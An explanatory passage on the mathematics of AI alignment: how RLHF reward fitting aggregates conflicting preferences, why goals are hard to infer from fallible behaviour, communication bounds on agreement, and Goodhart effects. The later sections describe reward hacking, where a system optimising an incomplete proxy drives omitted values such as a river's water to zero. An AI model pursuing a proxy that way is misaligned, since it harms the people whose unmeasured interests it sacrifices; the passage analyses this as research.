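3. Now count each answer as also tying with itself, which adds the same half-win to every total. The predicted average becomes the same function of *r*(*y*) for every answer, and it rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises.
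4. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. Score each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other two. A scores 0.6, because 60% prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. B scores 0.7, because 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. C scores 0.2. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these comparisons gives B the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer A to B. B's reward is about 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

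Without C in the comparisons, A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4 and gets the higher reward. Fitting a reward therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, as the Borda count does, because the ranking of A and B depends on whether C is included.

B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas two people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, and that critics accuse it of favouring bland ones. But many developers routinely reduce each pair's votes to the majority's choice before fitting, treating the rest as noise, and this can reverse the result. The fitted reward then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two and B wins one, so A comes first.

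In the valley's majority cycle, each plan wins one contest by two to one and loses the other by the same margin, so every plan has a Borda score of 0.5. The best fit therefore gives all three the same reward, and the formula for the policy leaves the model as it was before anyone gave it feedback.

No reward can fit such a cycle, and modelling the answers in more detail does not always bring it closer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) finds that more detail reduces one kind of error, because the model no longer confuses answers that people distinguish, but can increase another by exposing cycles that a cruder model hid. In the paper's experiments, which included three real sets of preference data, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total error.

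### Near-duplicate answers

An answer's Borda score depends on what else is in the pool, including how many versions of each answer there are. This matters for chatbots because the answers developers collect are often paraphrases of one another.

Suppose the pool in the five-person example gains three paraphrases of A, and people are evenly split between the four versions. Each version of A now scores

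(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5 = 0.54.

40% of people prefer B to each version of A, and everyone prefers B to C, so B scores 0.52. A's versions overtake B because the model happened to generate several versions of the same answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed in 2025. It weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. The four versions of A then split roughly the weight that A had alone, which would put B back in front. There is a proof that, with a small extra penalty on large rewards, a sufficiently close copy of an answer gets nearly the same reward as the original, and adding it barely changes any other reward.

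The proof assumes that people's preferences change smoothly as answers change. Someone must also choose how to measure how close two answers are. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" might be close by one measure, but patients would regard them as very different.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

The ideal reward at least respects unanimity. If everybody prefers *y* to *z*, *y* has the higher Borda score and gets the higher reward. But real reward models can't set each answer's reward separately. They calculate rewards from features of the answers, using one set of parameters, so that they can also score answers nobody has compared.

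Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, against two conditions. *Pareto optimality* is the same requirement to respect unanimous preferences. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority's preferences form a ranking that some weighted sum could produce, the fitted reward must produce it. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can violate both.

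Their counterexample describes three answers with the number pairs (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A larger group of people scores answers by adding the two numbers, and a smaller group prefers whichever answer has the lower first number, so the groups rank the three in opposite orders. The best fit to the votes ranks the answers as the larger group does but uses only the first number, because that spaces the answers evenly, which matches the votes best.

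The next example adds a close copy of each answer, with the copy of (0, 0) at (−0.01, 0.02). The larger group prefers this copy to the original because its numbers add up to 0.01 instead of 0, and the smaller group prefers it because its first number is lower. But the fitted reward still depends almost entirely on the first number and favours larger values, so it ranks the copy below the original, against everyone's wishes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a weighted sum could have produced the majority's ranking, so the fit violates the second condition as well.

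The reversal affects two nearly identical answers, and large groups of raters are seldom unanimous anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. An answer could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. They trace the problem to how fitting adds up errors. Comparisons that are frequent, or between very different answers, affect the total most, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous preference wrong if it adds little to that total.

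A more flexible reward function doesn't necessarily prevent violations of Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that they remain possible with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. They conjecture that the same is true of larger networks, including the kind used in chatbots.

Changing the data works better. They prove that fitting a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons evenly cover every direction in which answers can differ and all the differences have the same size. Developers can rescale the differences, but covering every direction may require new comparisons. Majority consistency can still fail, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. With two opposed camps, majority consistency would require the reward to switch completely from one camp's view to the other's as support passed 50%.

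Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that does not minimise a loss, satisfies both conditions and still produces a weighted sum. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm intended to be practical. It produced fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry fit on the data tested, including data with cycles. Running it efficiently with many answers remains an open problem.

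### How much welfare is lost

Suppose a reward model ranked answers exactly as a majority would. People could still end up much worse off than they need to be, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the choice matters. Say 51% of people prefer answer A by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 49% prefer answer B by 0.9. If everyone always picks the answer they like better, A wins. But B gives more welfare on average, by

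0.49 × 0.9 − 0.51 × 0.1 = 0.39.

People's inconsistency can help here. Someone with only a slight preference may pick A one day and B the next, while someone with a strong preference will nearly always pick the same answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by giving each person their own Bradley–Terry probabilities:

*P*(this person picks *y* over *z*) = σ(β(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))).

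Here *u* is the person's utility, between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. When β is 10, people who slightly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost never pick A. A wins 37% of comparisons, so B, the better answer, comes out ahead. A wins a majority only when β is above about 39.

Gölz and colleagues use this model to calculate *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the welfare that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of what was possible. If each person makes one comparison, then no method, however many people it asks, can guarantee a distortion below

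β/(4σ(β) − 2)

when there are many possible answers. The table gives this limit for three values of β, with the ceiling that Gölz and colleagues proved for RLHF when it has no penalty for leaving the starting model.

| β | How often people pick an answer they prefer by 0.1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best welfare this secures | Ceiling for RLHF without the penalty |
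|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 92% | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 39% | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 20% | 25.0 |

The limit comes from populations whose votes don't show which answer is best. With β at 10, suppose about 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The first group nearly always picks the special answer, and everyone else chooses the alternative slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer gives five times the average welfare of any other, but the votes would look the same whichever answer was special.

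Without the penalty, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice the lowest possible for large β. With the penalty, or an equivalent cap on how far the policy may move, its distortion can grow exponentially in β.

For example, suppose β is 10 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. Nearly everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but one person in 5,000 values only Y, at 1. Almost all the comparisons involve Z, which nearly always wins. When Z loses, it loses to Y slightly more often than to X, because a few people value only Y. The fitted reward therefore ranks Y above X, although people comparing the two directly would choose X 73% of the time.

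This does no harm if the policy can choose Z. But if the starting model almost never gives Z, and the penalty prevents the policy from learning to, the policy must choose between X and Y. It then mostly gives Y, and provides about 1/500 of the welfare that X would.

The example depends on people comparing a mix of answers very different from the mix the starting model produces. Developers can avoid this by having people compare the model's own answers, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Their results also treat one request at a time and assume that the policy can reach the best distribution of answers for it, so errors in generalising to new requests would add to any loss.

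### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy, rather than one that maximizes a single reward. Such a policy always exists if it can choose answers at random. Without a penalty, it is what voting theorists call a *maximal lottery*. In practice, developers approximate it through self-play, training the model against versions of itself.

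In the five-person example, A beats both other answers, so the lottery always picks A, whereas RLHF picked B. In the valley example, where preferences form a cycle, the lottery gives each plan a one-third chance. That is fairer than keeping the starting model's tendencies, but random choice is more tolerable in a chatbot than in a system that controls a river.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion in the table, with or without the penalty, as long as one compares it with policies no further from the starting model. The proof takes three steps:

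1. The curve σ is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens towards β. Write *m* = (σ(β) − ½)/β for its average slope between 0 and β. Then for any two utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1,

   σ(β(*u* − *v*)) − ½ ≤ β(*u*/4 − *mv*).

2. Let *u* be a person's utility from the Nash policy's answer and *v* their utility from the best policy's answer. Averaged over people and answers, the left side is how far the Nash policy's win rate exceeds one half. It can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every rival.
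3. So the average of *u*, divided by 4, is at least *m* times the average of *v*. The best policy's welfare is therefore at most 1/(4*m*) times the Nash policy's, and 1/(4*m*) is the limit that no method can beat.

This guarantees only an approximation. It holds for any mix of preferences, provided people choose as the model assumes, but a developer needs to know β to tell which row of the table applies. The guarantee also concerns only the worst case. With two answers, Nash learning and unpenalised RLHF pick the same one, so when 51% narrowly prefer A and everyone chooses consistently, Nash learning also picks A and loses the 0.39.

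Maximal lotteries also don't fully solve the problem of near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but a copy that differs even slightly can.

Recovering the lost intensity requires more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to reveal the mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences have a simple structure. How long people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel. RLHF and Nash learning pool everyone's choices, so extra comparisons from the same person don't improve the worst case for either method.

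### Groups, several rewards and limits on harm

A policy can do well on average but badly for one group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee from the whole population to every group on a list chosen in advance. A person may belong to several groups, and training still needs only one comparison from each person. The learned policy depends on which groups the user belongs to, so that no group would, on average, much prefer any fixed alternative.

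They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and using other ratings to measure welfare. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means it got about 93% of the welfare it would have had under the best single policy for that group, instead of 78%.

Small groups need many more comparisons, because the error depends on how many of a group's own members take part. The fishers are 60 of the valley's 2,060 townspeople and fishers, so making the guarantee as precise for them as for everyone together would take about 34 times as many comparisons. It would also require someone to have listed the fishers as a group.

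Developers can also train several reward functions, often by sorting people into clusters and fitting a reward to each. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to find, without clustering, a small set of rewards that together reproduce the observed vote shares. Three rewards, one for each group's ranking and each with a weight of one third, reproduce the valley's votes exactly, which no single reward could do.

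A chatbot can use such a set by showing several answers, choosing the one that suits the user, or varying its answers between conversations. These methods preserve disagreement, so they help less when everyone must live with the same decision, as in the valley.

For shared decisions, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating each person's utilities separately and then combining them under explicit limits. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome, such as the river's flow and the size of the harvest. A policy's average effect on those features is then enough to calculate everyone's welfare. Because welfare is a weighted sum of these effects, a rule such as "nobody may lose more than 0.2" becomes a linear constraint, and a computer can look for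 the policy that gives the highest total welfare while satisfying it.

They show how to include limits on harm to individuals or groups, and how to protect whoever would be worst off. If the utilities are right, the fishers could be guaranteed a limit on their losses even though the town outnumbers them. But the method, like any that adds up scores, requires a common scale and honest answers.

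## Whether a system can learn a population's goals

A limit on the fishers' losses protects them only if the system can identify what they would count as a loss. Training methods infer this from people's choices, usually on the assumption that people choose what they want except for random mistakes. But many mistakes aren't random, such as giving in to temptation, acting on false beliefs or keeping up old habits. A system that learns from people's behaviour therefore has to infer both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it.

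### One behaviour, many possible goals

Suppose the farm's manager opens the canal on hot afternoons and shuts it on cool ones. After watching her for years, the reservoir system can predict what she will do on any afternoon. It still can't tell which of these explanations is right:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| The biggest harvest this year | She makes no mistakes | Opening the canal for her whenever it is hot |
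| To save water | She gives in when the crops look thirsty | Locking the gate on hot afternoons |
| To save water | She wrongly believes that less water evaporates in the heat | Telling her the facts |
| Nothing in particular | She copies the previous manager | Leaving her alone |
| To ruin the crop | She always does the opposite of what would serve her goal | Shutting the canal on hot afternoons and opening it on cool ones |

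The last explanation is absurd, but it fits her behaviour as well as the others. The system could test the explanations by telling her about evaporation. If she then keeps the canal shut, she may have wanted to save water all along, or she may be easily persuaded.

In the coin experiment, moving the coin showed which goal the agent had learned. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even unlimited observation may not reveal the goals of people who make mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense and biases. A planner and reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is what the person does in every situation.

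Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system knows the human policy π perfectly. Their proof, which they call trivial, shows that every reward function *R* still fits π, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

The system also has no safe option, because whatever it does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Suppose it must choose between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1 to the manager. If it always picks the same action, it could lose 2, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss could still be 1.

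### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The main claim in Armstrong and Mindermann is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A very short program can turn any fitting pair into the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
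2. Some absurd pairs need hardly anything beyond the behaviour. One gives 1 point to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest score. Another gives 0 to everything, with a planner that ignores the scores and produces the behaviour anyway.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. The pair that most people would accept also separates the person's mistakes from their successes. That takes information beyond the behaviour, so this pair is probably more complex.

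According to the first absurd pair, the manager never makes a mistake. According to the second, she doesn't want anything.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a pair of planner and rewards fits the observed behaviour, reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner seek low scores instead of high ones gives the same behaviour. This takes only a short extra instruction, so the two pairs are about equally simple, but a system that maximised one pair's rewards would do as badly as possible by the other's.

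The claim that every reward function fits is a theorem, but the claims about simplicity are less formal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right pair can be written as just the symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open question.

Critics have replied that the same argument would count against believing in the laws of physics. Physicists explain what they observe by laws and starting conditions, but someone could instead propose that there are no laws, only a list of everything that ever happens. A short program can produce that list from the true laws and starting conditions, so by the same reasoning the list is about as simple as they are. Physicists still believe in laws, and they can reply that the shortest program for the list would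 probably contain them. Perhaps the shortest program for the manager's behaviour likewise contains her real goal, and a system could look for it there.

This is a good reply if people have something like a reward function in their heads, but that is much less certain than that the universe has laws. Under one of Armstrong's later posts, a reader asked whether even a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

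### What assumptions about people can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that it can't get from observation alone. They don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must already share some normative assumptions.

Weak assumptions do a lot of the work. If people are better than chance at getting what they want, the manager isn't trying to ruin the crop. If she also chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with reliability β, then

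ln(odds that she opens the canal) = β × (value of opening − value of shutting).

Suppose she opens it on nine hot afternoons out of ten. The odds are then 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2, so with β at 1, opening it is worth about 2.2 more to her than shutting it. Enough choices of this kind would reveal how she values everything, except for the scale of those values.

But suppose the sight of thirsty crops adds a temptation *b* that has nothing to do with what she wants. Her choices then reveal only the sum:

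value of opening − value of shutting + *b* = 2.2.

Opening is worth 2.2 more if *b* is 0, but 0.8 less if *b* is 3, in which case she would be glad if someone locked the gate. Watching her on more hot afternoons can't show which value of *b* is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which systems failed because they assumed people's errors were random, when people kept making the same mistake.

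One way to measure the temptation is to watch her when her goal is known. Suppose she plays a reservoir game whose payments make shutting the canal worth 2 more to her than opening it, but she still opens it on 73% of hot afternoons. The logarithm of those odds is about 1, so −2 + *b* = 1, and the temptation *b* is 3. It follows that she would rather keep the canal shut on the farm. The system has then learned her goal, provided she is as easily tempted on the farm as in the game and cared only about the payment while playing.

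Guarantees for whole populations, such as the distortion bound for Nash learning, depend on similar conditions. If everyone feels the same temptation, the method counts it as part of their welfare.

Populations add another ambiguity, because the same votes can reflect disagreement or indecision. Suppose each resident of a valley votes once on whether to store water or release it, and 75% choose to store it. Three quarters of them may firmly want to store it while the rest firmly want to release it, or every resident may slightly prefer storing it and choose it 75% of the time. Only the first case has a minority to protect. A second vote can distinguish the cases. All residents would repeat their choice in the first case, but only about 62.5% would in the second (0.75² + 0.25²), unless they remembered their first answer and stuck to it.

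A second vote wouldn't help with the townspeople who have learned to ask for only 6 units of water. They would vote for 6 again whether they want 6 or want 10 and have stopped asking for it. So people's behaviour can support a guarantee that a system has learned their goals only if the system's assumptions about how they choose are correct.

### How much people would have to tell the system

Even with the right assumptions, people might have too much to explain. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies this by treating alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. There are *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* tasks. Each task has an objective *f*, which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1, and there are *D* possible states. The agents start with different beliefs and different information. They announce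 what score they expect and revise their estimates when they hear from the others. They have succeeded when, for every task and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

Pr(|E*ᵢ*[*f*] − E*ₖ*[*f*]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

In words, their expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

Suppose a fisher and the reservoir system are estimating whether a plan to give the river less water this week is safe. It is safe unless the fish are spawning and no rain is coming. Both agents initially think the four combinations of spawning and rain are equally likely. The fisher then learns that the fish are spawning, and the system learns that no rain is coming, so each puts the chance that the plan is safe at 0.5. When the fisher announces 0.5, the system infers that the fish are spawning, because otherwise she would have said 1. It now knows the plan is unsafe and announces 0, and she lowers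 her estimate to 0.

These two started from the same probabilities, which real people and machines often won't. Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents can reach agreement anyway. For each task, they first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a single set of starting probabilities, which takes at most about *N*²*D* messages. They then follow a protocol that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in 2005. As long as they disagree, somebody soon hears a surprising number and changes their estimate by about ε, and the change is as likely to be up as down. An estimate that has to stay between 0 and 1 can make only about 1/ε² such moves. Altogether the agents need at most, up to a constant factor,

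*M N*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

For one objective and two agents, this bound is of order *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, the second term is 4 million. *D* depends on how complicated the world is. If 30 yes-or-no features describe it, such as whether the fish are spawning, *D* is 2³⁰, about a billion, and each additional feature doubles it. The bound stays the same if the agents announce "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers.

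This is a probabilistic guarantee, since the chance that the agents fail to agree on all *M* tasks is at most δ. It also requires the agents to reason perfectly, report honestly and know what the others can tell apart.

The formula gives a sufficient number of messages, which may be more than necessary. For the valley's 2,060 townspeople and fishers, *N*⁷ is about 1.6 × 10²³, but a better protocol might need far fewer. Nayebi also proves lower bounds on the number of messages any protocol needs in the hardest cases. In the table, ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are.

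| Kind of protocol | Bits needed in the hardest cases, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Any protocol | *M N*² log(1/ε) |
| The agents' beliefs don't end up further apart than they started | *M N*² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| The agents first establish common starting probabilities, and each bit can shift the evidence only by a limited factor | *M N*² (*D*ν + log(1/ε)) |

In the third row, *D* appears in both the lower and upper bounds. With one objective, two agents, 30 features and ν at 0.1, the agents need over 100 million bits, ignoring constant factors. Two computers could exchange that many in seconds, but a person answering one yes-or-no question every second would need more than three years without a break.

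The *N*² in the first bound may be too high. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the work, bases that bound on a case where every agent holds a random number and all of them must estimate the total. The proof counts each pair of agents separately, but the agents could instead send their numbers to one agent, accurate to about ε/*N*, and get the total back. This takes only about *N* log(*N*/ε) bits. The objection doesn't affect the growth with *M*, on which the conclusion about human values mainly depends.

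### Whether "all human values" are too many

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". Even his agents, which have unlimited computing power and never lie or misunderstand one another, need more messages for each additional objective, and real people can only do worse. If people had a separate value for every state of the world, the number of objectives and messages would grow exponentially with the number of features describing the world. He therefore wants people to agree on a short list of objectives. One candidate is that a system lets people correct it and switch it off.

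Each objective requires few bits, however. By the first lower bound, two agents who want to agree on 1,000 objectives to within 0.01 need about 7,000 bits, roughly a long paragraph of text. The total becomes alarming only when there are very many objectives. With one for each of a billion states, the agents need about 7 billion bits. But a single rule such as "the town drinks first" covers all billion states at once, so the conclusion depends on how many separate values people have, which can't be determined from the theorem.

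The agents in these proofs may be ideal, but the problems are the hardest possible. Two people's beliefs about 30 features could differ in a billion ways if every combination were a special case. If the features are independent, 30 probabilities describe the beliefs completely. If each pair of features can also interact, 435 more numbers are enough. Human values and beliefs are surely messier, but they have patterns. Nayebi accepts that alignment becomes tractable when people limit their objectives and use such structure. He has shown that no method is efficient for every conceivable set of values, but there may still be one that is efficient for the values people have.

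The position paper *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) claims a comparable limit for RLHF. It argues that no RLHF system can closely represent diverse values, be practical to train, and withstand attacks and changed conditions all at once. This limit also leaves room for approximation, because a developer could accept a system that represents people's values less closely.

The most extreme figures in Nayebi are for agents with limited computing power, which estimate one another's beliefs by drawing samples. In one example, two such agents share their starting probabilities and want to agree on one objective, with ε and δ both at a half. The bound on the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. But this is an upper bound for one protocol, which has to make the agents nearly indistinguishable from perfect reasoners, so it doesn't show that ordinary agreement takes anywhere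 near that long.

Nayebi also gives a lower bound on the number of samples that protocols of this kind need. If two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν because of one rare state, they may need about 1/ν samples to find the difference. In the worst case, ν shrinks exponentially as *D* grows, so the number of samples grows exponentially. He infers that some rare and harmful states will always be missed, and that people should focus their checks on situations where safety is at stake. For the reservoir, this means spending more time checking the case of a cracked dam than checking ordinary weeks.

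The advice is sensible, but the bound is less worrying than it looks. A tiny difference in belief hardly changes an estimate between 0 and 1 unless the rare state occurs, so the agents could usually agree to within ε without ever finding that state. If the rare state would be a catastrophe, people can write an objective specifically about it.

### Agreeing on an estimate without sharing an aim

The agents in this framework all use the same objective for a given task. The fisher and the reservoir system both treated the fish as important and were unsure only whether the plan was safe for them. A farmer could agree with both of them that the plan will kill the fish and still want the plan carried out.

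One objective could be how much the fishers like a plan, and another could be how much the farmers like it. Everybody might then agree on both scores, which would give the system accurate information about the conflict but wouldn't resolve it, because the valley's residents would still have to decide how to combine the scores. Nayebi points out that an objective can also record which action is best, so that the agents agree on what to do. But somebody first has to choose a utility function for the task.

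Agreement doesn't make an estimate true, either. Before the fisher spoke, she and the system both estimated a 0.5 chance that the plan was safe, but it would have killed the fish.

### What training on text already supplies

In an online discussion of Nayebi's result, one reader suggested that a language model might already have most of the information about people's values before anyone explains them, because developers first train it on enormous amounts of text (pretraining). The reader argued that human values could be complex and fragile and still be almost entirely deducible from that text, so that people would only need to give the model the right pointer to them.

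Nayebi replied that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of possibilities. The system has to resolve the same ambiguity during pretraining to construct the pointer, so the lower bound applies at whatever stage the system acquires the bits. The reader accepted this but answered that some bits are much easier to acquire than others. Thirty trillion tokens, the word fragments that models train on, amount to about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the model can store.

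The two hardly contradict each other. The bound measures how much information the agents need, whereas the reader cares about how much of it people have to provide by hand. In the 30-feature example, the text has about ten million times as many bits as the third lower bound requires, though most have nothing to do with anybody's values. But with a little over 50 features, the hardest case would need more bits than the text contains. Pretraining can therefore save people a great deal of explaining if their values have structure, but it can't supply enough information in the worst case.

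The pointer also brings back the problem of telling goals from mistakes. People write that they regret things, call one another foolish and apologise, so a model that learns to predict text learns a good deal about what people count as a mistake. These may be the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share. But writing is also behaviour, and somebody has to decide when to take it at face value. If the farm's manager writes that she regrets opening the canal, she may mean it, or she may know that the owner reads her reports. And if the fishers rarely write anything down, a model could learn a lot about the farm from those reports but almost nothing about what the river is worth to the fishers.

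## What happens when a slightly wrong goal is pursued hard

A system that has learned a lot about the farm and little about the river may have a goal that is nearly right. If its estimate of every plan's worth is within ε of the truth, the plan it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But the loss can be very large if the goal is nearly right only in the sense that it leaves out one thing or misjudges a few plans.

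Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A full canal may be a good sign that the valley is doing well, but it stops being one when a system starts draining the river to fill the canal.

### Leaving out one use of the water

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. An AI system keeps changing the world to raise a proxy that counts only some of these attributes.

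If this process converges, every attribute left out of the goal ends at its minimum. As long as any of an attribute remains, the system can give up a little more of it to gain something the goal includes.

Suppose the valley has 12 units of water to divide among the farm, the town and the river, which matter equally, and the proxy leaves out the river. The fair split is 4, 4, 4, but the system chooses 6, 6, 0. The cost depends on how people value water:

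| Total value | At 4, 4, 4 | At 6, 6, 0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the amounts | 12 | 12 | None |
| Sum of their square roots | 6 | 4.90 | 18% |
| Sum of their logarithms | 4.16 | Falls without limit as the river's share nears 0 | Unbounded |

In the first row, water in the canal fully replaces water in the river. With square roots, it replaces it only partly, but emptying the river removes just the 2 points it contributed before. With logarithms, every halving of the river's water subtracts another 0.69 points, and no amount of water elsewhere makes up for losing all of it. The harm therefore depends on how well other goods can replace the omitted one. With ten equally important uses instead of three, leaving one out would cause a loss of about 5% under square roots, but the loss under logarithms would still be unbounded.

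Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's wellbeing below any given level. The first condition is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough to do that much damage. The square-root valley fails the second condition because the amount of water in the river can't fall below zero, which limits the damage.

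The damage may not show at first. If the old water managers gave the farm and the town 2 units each and the river 8, total value, measured as the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, was 5.66. As the system takes water from the river, value rises to 6 at the fair split of 4 units each, then falls to 4.90 when the river has none. Someone who checked halfway would conclude that the proxy was working.

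*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the result to necessities such as fresh water and oxygen, and adds another reason for delay. If every existing technology that supplies the goods in the proxy also supplies the omitted good, people keep getting that good until somebody invents a technology that doesn't supply it. In the same way, leaky old gates would protect the river until the company replaced them.

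### Whether any simplified goal is safe

Perhaps the company could find a simpler goal that never conflicts with the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. More exactly, two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

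where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average totals that a policy earns under each.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If its proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which is worse for the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a worse result, even though the proxy leaves out the kitchen.

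But that holds only if the robot can't act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on the proxy, and its true reward is also 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time scores only 0.9 on the proxy, but its true reward is 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system may choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or treats them all as equal. Because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, any other proxy allows some small change in behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because it still leaves room for such changes.

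Exceptions exist when the system chooses from a finite list of policies. If those policies don't all behave alike, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. However, the proof constructs this proxy by altering the true reward until two policies with different scores tie, so a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't use this method.

The theorem rules out a strong guarantee, but hackable proxies can be harmless. Suppose every unit of water is really worth 1 wherever it goes, but the proxy values river water at 0.99 per unit. The proxy is hackable because it ranks giving the farm 11.95 units above giving the river 12, even though the river plan is worth more. Yet the plans it ranks highest use all 12 units on the farm and the town, and no other plan is worth more than these.

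Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. They cite an experiment in which optimising nine hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five cases. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only if optimising a proxy that was correlated with the true reward leaves people worse off than the starting policy did. A proxy can pass this weaker test and still be far from the best.

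### When a catastrophic goal passes the test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate an alignment technique must be to exclude the worst goals. It defines a goal as catastrophic if pursuing it with ever more power drives human value to its lowest possible level, whichever optimisation method the system uses.

In their simplest case, the world has finitely many states, and people and the system each score every state from 0 to 1. The technique guarantees only that the scores differ in at most a share β of the states. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic goal can meet this guarantee as soon as β allows a single error. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches, which has four states. The system agrees with people about three of them but gives the fourth, in which two trains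 crash, a score of 1, the highest of the four. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 states, so even a β of one in a million allows such an error.

Perfect states make the test easier to pass safely. A goal is catastrophic only if it ranks the worst state above every perfect one, which requires scoring all the perfect states wrongly. If 50 of 1,000 water plans are perfect and people's scores take at least three different values, a catastrophic goal must score at least 51 plans wrongly, or 5.1% of them.

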